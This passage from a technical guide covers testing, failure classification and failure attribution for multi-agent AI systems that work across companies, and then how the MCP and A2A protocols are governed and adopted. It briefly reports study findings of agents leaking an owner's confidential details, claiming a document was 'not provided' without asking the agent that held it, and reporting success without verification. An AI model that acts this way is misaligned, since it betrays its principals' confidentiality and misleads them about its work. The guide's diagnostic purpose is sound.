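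A successful outcome can also hide bad behaviour. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which each agent acted for a different person or organisation and kept private files. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one scenario, a vendor and its client settled a dispute over a service outage for $24,000. The settlement passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had revealed confidential details about the cause of the outage. The planner could likewise tell the supplier its spending limit and still buy the bearings on time. The engineers should therefore read the messages and score each agent against its owner's instructions.

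The overall score may also be a poor measure of how well the specialist agents perform. In the same study, replacing the lead agent changed scores considerably, but replacing the specialists raised scores about as often as it lowered them. This was partly because the scoring rewarded long final documents, which the lead agent wrote.

### With an agent removed, slowed or wrong

The manufacturer can't ask the carrier's real agent to give a wrong date on purpose, but its engineers can write a stand-in, a small program that replays the agent's saved replies with chosen changes.

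| Fault | Test | What the planner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The delivery agent's address doesn't respond | Try another approved carrier or tell an employee |
| Slowed | The stock agent answers after 20 minutes | Place no order without the answer, and don't order twice when it arrives |
| Wrong | The confirmation says Monday, but the booking says Thursday | Look up the booking before cancelling anything |

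Shekkizhar and colleagues found agents that would fail each of these tests. Some reported that a document was "not provided" without ever asking the agent that had it. Whether they asked depended mostly on whether the task named that agent. The test request should therefore be something like "find a replacement for the late bearings", without naming the agent to contact. When partners were slow, lead agents often finished before the replies arrived, and this happened more often in larger teams.

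The results for wrong information were worse. The researchers found no run in which an agent, unprompted, checked another agent's factual claim against a source. They relied partly on automated tagging, so they may have missed a few cases, but such checks were clearly rare. Even noticing a contradiction often didn't help. One shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim of "restock in 18 days" conflicted with a warehouse list showing units in stock, but still gave up on the purchase. The planner will probably fail the third test unless its program forces the lookup.

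### The MAST study of failures

When a test fails, engineers need to know what kind of failure it was. The best-known classification is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts 14 types of failure into three groups. The researchers developed it by reading 150 traces closely. After several rounds of refining the definitions, the annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An LLM judge then labelled over 1,600 traces from seven frameworks.

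*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) counted how many of these traces contained each group:

| Group | Share of traces | In the late-shipment case |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 58.1% | The planner ignores its spending limit |
| Misalignment between agents | 53.3% | The stock agent knows about a reservation but doesn't mention it |
| Task verification | 55.2% | The planner reports success without checking the booking |

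The shares add up to more than 100% because one trace can contain several failures. About a quarter of the traces contained none.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two systems. ChatDev, a simulated software company, solved 25.0% of a set of programming tasks. Clearer role instructions raised this to 34.4%, and a new workflow raised it to 40.6%. In a maths system built with AG2, a better prompt raised accuracy from about 85% to 90%. ChatDev still failed most of its tasks, and the researchers concluded that fixing many failures would require deeper changes.

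MAST's groups are still a good checklist, but its percentages are probably a poor guide to a system built in 2026. Many of the traces come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* excluded 597 AG2 traces because nearly all of them failed to show when one agent took over from another, and 30 more because the system had only one agent, so more than a third of the data is of little use for studying handoffs. *MASIF* (2026) kept only 1,048 traces, leaving out those whose outcomes it couldn't verify or reproduce.

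MAST also misses many everyday faults. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub, and 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. The researchers inspected 50 of the reports individually and judged that 39 didn't fit. However, MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. The classification by Shekkizhar and colleagues suits agents with different owners better because it covers leaks, collusion and records that disagree between companies, but they don't estimate how common each failure is.

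### Naming the agent and the step

A failed run may contain several mistakes, and most of them may not matter. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if the run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*′ be the same run with one agent's action corrected at one step. The mistake is decisive if

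*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

The definition still requires judgement. It allows the later steps to change and become correct too, so taken literally it could make even a trivial early slip decisive. In practice, the annotators looked for the most serious mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers tested three ways of having GPT-4o identify which agent caused each failure and at which step. The figures below are averages over both types of system in the dataset, with and without giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the original task.

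| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half of the log with the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's main results, 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent that failed and 14.2% in identifying the decisive step, come from different methods. The step accuracy is barely better than guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

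Rough answers can still be useful. On logs from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, reading the whole log identified a step within five of the correct one 43% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified which agent caused the most failures. A company with hundreds of failed runs could use these methods to decide which agent to improve first.

Newer models do much better. *CatchBench* (2026) gave models the whole log at once, and GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45% of failed runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed it about half the time. The runs differ from the 2025 ones, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but easier logs alone probably don't explain such a large improvement.

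Better methods for tracing failures help too. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps depend on which, then estimates how correcting each one would change the outcome. This improved accuracy at finding the faulty step on Who&When by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports better step accuracy, but its method was worse at identifying the responsible agent in some long logs. *ASCon* (2026) trained a model to identify both, and on its main benchmark the model found the right agent 81.6% of the time and the right step 63.9% of the time.

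Perfect accuracy may not be possible, because experts can disagree about which mistake was decisive. The annotators of *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) discussed each uncertain case until they all agreed. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts labeled each of 289 runs, to allow for more than one reasonable answer. An engineer should treat a model's answer as a suggestion of where to look first.

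### Joining traces from three companies

All these methods start with a complete log, but the manufacturer has only its own part of it. To find out why the truck came for nothing, the three companies have to combine their records.

OpenTelemetry records each operation, such as a model call or a database query, as a span with a start time, an end time and any labels the developer adds. Every span in a job carries the same trace ID, along with the ID of the span that caused it. When the planner contacts the carrier, it can send the trace ID and the ID of its current span in a standard header called `traceparent`. If the carrier's software continues the trace, an engineer can later search both companies' records for that trace ID.

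The carrier's gateway might drop the header or start a new trace, so the companies need a second way to match records. Ghumare recommends labelling spans with A2A's task and context IDs from the start. The planner and the delivery agent both use the ID `task-58` for the booking, but that ID covers only the work between those two agents. The bearings order belongs to a different task on the supplier's server, so the planner also has to record which tasks belong to order `ord_5521`.

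Even with matching IDs, the manufacturer can't read the carrier's spans. A2A agents are opaque to each other, and the carrier's prompts may contain other customers' data. This makes it hard to tell whether an agent made a mistake or lied. Shekkizhar and colleagues could check whether an agent lacked a file because they controlled every agent's computer, but no company involved in the late shipment has that control.

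The companies running the agents could agree in advance to share a limited record of each task. For any task ID, each company would provide the message its agent received, the data the agent's answer relied on, the time the agent read that data, and the reply it sent. The companies' clocks also need to agree, or the combined trace could show a reply before its request.

### Tracing the wrong date

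Suppose all three companies share these records after the assembly line stops. The combined trace looks like this:

| Time | Owner | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04:10 | Carrier | The delivery agent reads the booking: arrival Thursday, invoice Monday |
| 10:04:13 | Carrier | Its model writes "arrives Monday" |
| 10:04:14 | Manufacturer | The planner receives the confirmation for `task-58` |
| 10:05:02 | Manufacturer | The planner decides to cancel `ord_5521` |
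| 10:05:05 | Supplier | The stock agent cancels the order |
| 11:20:00 | Supplier | Another customer buys the bearings |

The engineers can start at the bottom row and check, for each row, whether a correct action there would have saved the delivery. The sale at 11:20 wasn't a mistake, because the stock agent was following a valid request. The planner's decision at 10:05:02 is a candidate, because looking up the booking would have shown Thursday. But the delivery agent's mistake at 10:04:13 is the decisive error, because it came first and correcting it would also have saved the delivery.

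This conclusion depends on the carrier's first record. Without it, the manufacturer would know which agent sent the wrong date but not why. If at 10:04 the booking had listed Monday and a clerk had corrected it later, the decisive error would be in the carrier's booking system, and changing the delivery agent's model or prompt wouldn't fix it.

The engineers can test their explanation by replaying the run from the confirmation onwards, 20 times with Monday and 20 times with Thursday. If the planner cancels in 18 of the Monday replays and none of the Thursday replays, the date very probably caused the cancellation. If it often cancels with Thursday too, the planner has another fault.

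The carrier made the decisive error, but the manufacturer should still make its planner look up the booking before cancelling, because that would also catch wrong dates from other carriers.

### Acceptance checklist

The manufacturer could put the system into use once all of these are true:

- Each partner's card is valid for the A2A version that the planner uses, and its running agent passes the same tests as its card promises.
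- Each pair of agents can handle a question, a cancellation and a dropped connection without creating a duplicate order or booking.
- The whole task succeeds 59 times in a row on the partners' test systems, or the buyer has accepted a higher failure rate in writing.
- No agent reveals prices, limits or customer data that its owner told it to keep private.
- With each partner in turn removed, slowed or wrong, the planner recovers or asks an employee for help.
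- Starting from one order number, an engineer can find every related task at all three companies.
- Each partner has agreed which records it will keep, for how long, and how quickly it will share them after a failure.
- Someone is responsible for repeating the tests whenever a model, prompt, library or agent card changes.

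## Choosing which specifications to depend on

An integration that passes every test can still break later if the protocol's maintainers change the specification. Before the manufacturer builds its planner around MCP and A2A, it should find out who controls them, who else relies on them and how hard they would be to replace.

### Who controls MCP and A2A

MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation announced on December 9, 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Linux Foundation Says New Organization Brings Open Governance to Agentic AI*, the new foundation started with Anthropic's MCP, Block's agent program goose, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md. A2A joined in August 2026. It was already a Linux Foundation project, so the move mainly put it under the same body as MCP.

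The Agentic AI Foundation grew from fewer than 40 members at its launch to more than 250 by the time A2A joined, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*. Eight of them are Platinum members, listed by the unofficial site mcpowered as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has one seat on the Technical Committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings, but a carrier that joined at a lower level wouldn't get a seat.

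According to mcpowered, the committee decides which projects to admit, while each protocol's maintainers still decide most technical changes. Before the move, A2A had its own steering committee, which could settle most questions by majority vote under *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*. The manufacturer therefore has to follow each protocol's announcements as well as the foundation's.

### What the official standards bodies have published

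The US standards agency NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. Its three aims are to support industry-led standards, to support open-source protocols, and to research agent security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). NIST has issued a request for information on security, held listening sessions and published the identity paper by Booth and colleagues. None of this is binding on companies, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects that the resulting standards could influence purchasing requirements and supervision by regulators.

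The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the Internet's core protocols, has two working groups on related problems, but neither covers handing a task to another agent. One works on ways for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, and the other on ways for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*).

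A third group might. On July 23, 2026, people at an IETF meeting in Vienna discussed whether to form a working group on agent communication. The draft minutes, IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), give the results of several non-binding votes:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place for the work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
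| Is the proposed scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form the group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review documents? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Most people supported forming the group with this charter, even though most thought the proposed scope was wrong. Far more people volunteered to write documents than to build software, which is a bad sign for anyone hoping to use the result soon. The proposal centred on a new layer for managing sessions. One participant pointed out that MCP was about to remove its sessions, and it did so five days later. Another asked why the people behind MCP and A2A would rebuild their protocols on top of a new layer.

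Individuals keep submitting Internet-Drafts. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocol* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026) sets out requirements for a protocol, but the draft has no formal standing and expires in January 2027.

A World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) community group on agent protocols published the first draft of a protocol in August 2025, and its members were still discussing a formal proposal in May 2026, according to a meeting notice from Xu (2026). The W3C states that community groups don't necessarily represent the views of its members or staff.

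Even finished IETF and W3C standards bind a company only if a law, a customer's purchasing rules or a contract requires them. For the late shipment, the contract between the manufacturer and the carrier matters most, because it can name the exact version of A2A that both must support.

### What the adoption figures count

A company choosing a protocol will see several kinds of adoption figures. The last row of this table is the most relevant to the manufacturer.

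| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | More than 150 organisations support A2A | Whether they run any A2A agents |
| Downloads | Nearly 500 million a month for MCP's SDKs | How many teams are behind them |
| Published addresses | 421 providers with an A2A agent card | Whether anyone sends them tasks |
| Use between organisations | Huawei's assistant and Tencent's WeChat | How much work passes between them |

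The figure of 150 comes from the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), which counts organisations "supporting the standard". A company could be counted without having sent a task to another company's agent. The April announcement said "more than 150" and the foundation still said "over 150" in August, so the figure doesn't show whether support grew between those months.

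The Model Context Protocol project reports "close to half-a-billion" downloads a month across its Tier 1 SDKs, the official libraries with the fullest support, which then covered TypeScript, Python, Go and C#. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at over 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year. Both figures are rounded, so they are compatible.

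But the number of downloads can far exceed the number of users. A team whose automated tests install the library afresh 100 times a day adds 3,000 downloads a month, and about 170,000 such teams would account for the whole half-billion. Installing an agent framework that includes the library also adds a download, even if the developer never connects to an MCP server. The fourfold growth probably reflects rising use, but the number of automated builds may have grown too.

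Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, gives a better measure, one that counts work agents did. In a statement for MCP's release, it said that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month. The figure covers only one company and comes from a promotional text.

Published agent addresses are a better sign that a specification is in use than endorsements are, though many published A2A cards have faults. In advertising, the standards group IAB Tech Lab keeps a registry of MCP and A2A agents and checks the company behind each entry. PPC Land reported that the registry reached ten entries when Amazon joined.

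The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) gives the clearest examples of A2A in use between organisations. Huawei has made A2A the protocol between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to phone assistants of this kind, so that a user can ask the assistant to start a WeChat call. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks handled this way.

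Other evidence suggests that A2A use is low. Dougherty, a developer who likes the protocol, wrote in September 2026 that it "continues to have low usage" and that even advanced multi-agent work still happens on a single machine. This is an informed impression without figures. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. If those firms were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 43%. "Use" could also mean either that a firm's product accepts A2A or that the firm exchanges tasks with others. AI firms are also a poor guide to use among suppliers and carriers.

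These figures are consistent with the 150 endorsements, since A2A seems to be widely available but not yet widely used between companies. MCP is used much more, mainly to connect agents to tools. The manufacturer can get better evidence by asking the carrier how many outside customers sent its agent a task last month.

### Arguments over standardising early

The main argument for an early standard is that companies stop building the same connections repeatedly. Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform, estimates that custom connections to the platforms that sell advertising space will take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 days on a shared standard (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). This is one executive's forecast, since neither of the industry's two protocols is in large-scale use. A popular claim that MCP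 makes deployment 40–60% faster has even less support. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* reports that a search for its source found no survey, case study or named company.

Having two rival standards reduces the saving. IAB Tech Lab's COO says the two advertising protocols, AAMP and AdCP, overlap on 13 functions (Rijo, 2026, *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*). If Adform had to support both at 50 days each, the work would take 100 days, still far less than 250, but Adform would have to follow two sets of changes. Flanagan found less duplication between the IETF and W3C than people might expect, so rivalry seems worse in some areas than in others.

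A standard can also make it easier to change suppliers. Dougherty chose A2A even though it isn't widely used, because he can replace the framework behind his agent without rebuilding the agent's interface. This benefit doesn't depend on how many other companies use A2A.

The first objection is that an early standard may lock in the wrong design. For example, developers built servers around MCP's sessions, then had to change those servers when the July revision removed sessions. At the IETF meeting, Stephen Farrell suggested waiting to fill the gaps until others had shown that agents could pass authorisation information safely. The history of networking gives some support for waiting. TCP/IP's documents described software that already ran, whereas the designers of the OSI protocols spent years on specifications and then found many of them impractical, according to hungyichen.pages.dev.

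Supporters can reply that MCP's maintainers learned about the problem with sessions because so many people used them. At the same IETF meeting, Suhas Nandakumar argued that waiting causes problems too, because dozens of frameworks already need custom code to connect to each other. Both sides have a point, and whether to standardize now or wait depends on what is being standardized. Companies have enough experience with task IDs and progress updates to agree on them now. They have much less experience with passing a buyer's authority through three companies' agents, so a standard for that is more likely to need replacing.

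Another objection is that large vendors gain control. David Mooter, an analyst at Forrester, told Branscombe that organisations were in a "land grab" to establish their own protocols. The Agentic AI Foundation replies that A2A's partners include direct competitors, who would not stay together under one company's control. That is a good argument against control by Google alone, but eight large companies could still favour designs that suit their own cloud services. A2A's open licence offers some protection because it lets a company keep using an old version or change it, but an old version is useful only while partners support it too.

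The last objection is that many systems can share one flaw. Before the July revision of MCP fixed its login procedure, a client that used several login servers could mistake which one had sent it a code. Even software that followed the earlier specification exactly could have this weakness. But a private connection can contain the same mistake, with far fewer people looking for it. A shared specification needs only one correction, though every client and server still has to install it. The manufacturer should therefore know which of its systems use each protocol and be able to update them quickly.

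### A selection procedure

The manufacturer could go through these steps for each connection it needs:

1. Define the need. Write down what the two programs must exchange, how long an answer may take and whether either side might have questions. If one fixed request gets one fixed answer, an ordinary web API is probably enough. This is an address where a program sends a request in a documented format and gets data back.
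2. Look for working implementations. There should be a maintained library in the language of each side, and the partner should offer a test address. Ignore lists of supporters.
3. Check the tests. MCP's maintainers grade their SDKs in tiers, and in 2026 the Ruby library reached the top tier after passing all the conformance tests for two versions (Model Context Protocol Blog). For A2A, an interoperability specification was still on the roadmap in April 2026, so the manufacturer has to do more testing itself.
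4. Find out how much notice users get before a breaking change. MCP normally promises twelve months before it removes a deprecated feature. An Internet-Draft comes with no such promise. For A2A, the stable version in November 2026 was 1.0.1, with 1.1 close to release, so the manufacturer should read the changes in 1.1 before it starts building.
5. Estimate the cost of leaving. Include the work of replacing the protocol and the chance of having to do so.

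The last step fits into a simple calculation. Let *n* be the number of partners and *c* the days needed for a custom connection to each. A standard takes *s* days to set up once and *a* days for each partner, and there is a probability *q* of having to abandon it at a cost of *L* days. The standard is cheaper if

*n* × *c* > *s* + *n* × *a* + *q* × *L*.

Suppose a custom connection takes 15 days per partner. The standard takes 20 days to set up and five more for each partner, and has a 30% chance of failing, which would add 20 days of work (*L*). With two partners, custom connections take 30 days and the standard takes an expected 36. With three, the totals are 45 and 41. The company can lower *L* by keeping all the code for a protocol in one module, so that the rest of the planner works only with orders and bookings.

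### Choices for the late shipment

By this calculation, the manufacturer's two partners are just too few to justify a standard. But the supplier and the carrier already run A2A agents, and a custom connection would take their developers' time as well. They might refuse to build one or charge for it. The manufacturer could therefore make these choices:

| Need | Choice | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Check the supplier's unreserved stock | Web API, if the supplier offers one | Ask the stock agent over A2A |
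| Book a truck | A2A 1.0 | An employee books it by phone |
| Connect the company's own agents to its databases | MCP | Tools written for each framework |
| Prove who is ordering | OAuth, with keys exchanged under the contract | A separate account with each partner |
| Find another carrier | A list of approved carriers | An employee looks for one |

The stock check suits a web API because the question hardly varies. The planner's program could request `/stock/BRG-6205` from the supplier's server and receive the number of boxes on the shelf and the number reserved. Ordinary code can subtract one from the other, so neither side needs a model that might misreport the result. The supplier can also offer the API without following any agent protocol's release schedule. This approach works less well when the manufacturer has 30 suppliers with 30 different APIs, and a shared specification is then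 worth the effort.

A web API could also handle the truck booking, but the manufacturer and the carrier would have to design their own task states and ways of handling questions and cancellations, most of which A2A already provides.

The manufacturer can use different approaches with different partners, and newer designs also allow for a mixture. The Personal Agent Protocol, for example, connects people's own agents to companies and lets a company take part through its existing APIs, web pages, an MCP server or an agent.

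The contract should require the carrier to give six months' notice before dropping A2A 1.0 and to provide a test address for whatever replaces it. The planner should store the carrier's booking number in the manufacturer's own database, along with the A2A task ID. If the carrier's A2A service stops working on Wednesday night, an employee can then call with the booking number and confirm that the truck is still coming.
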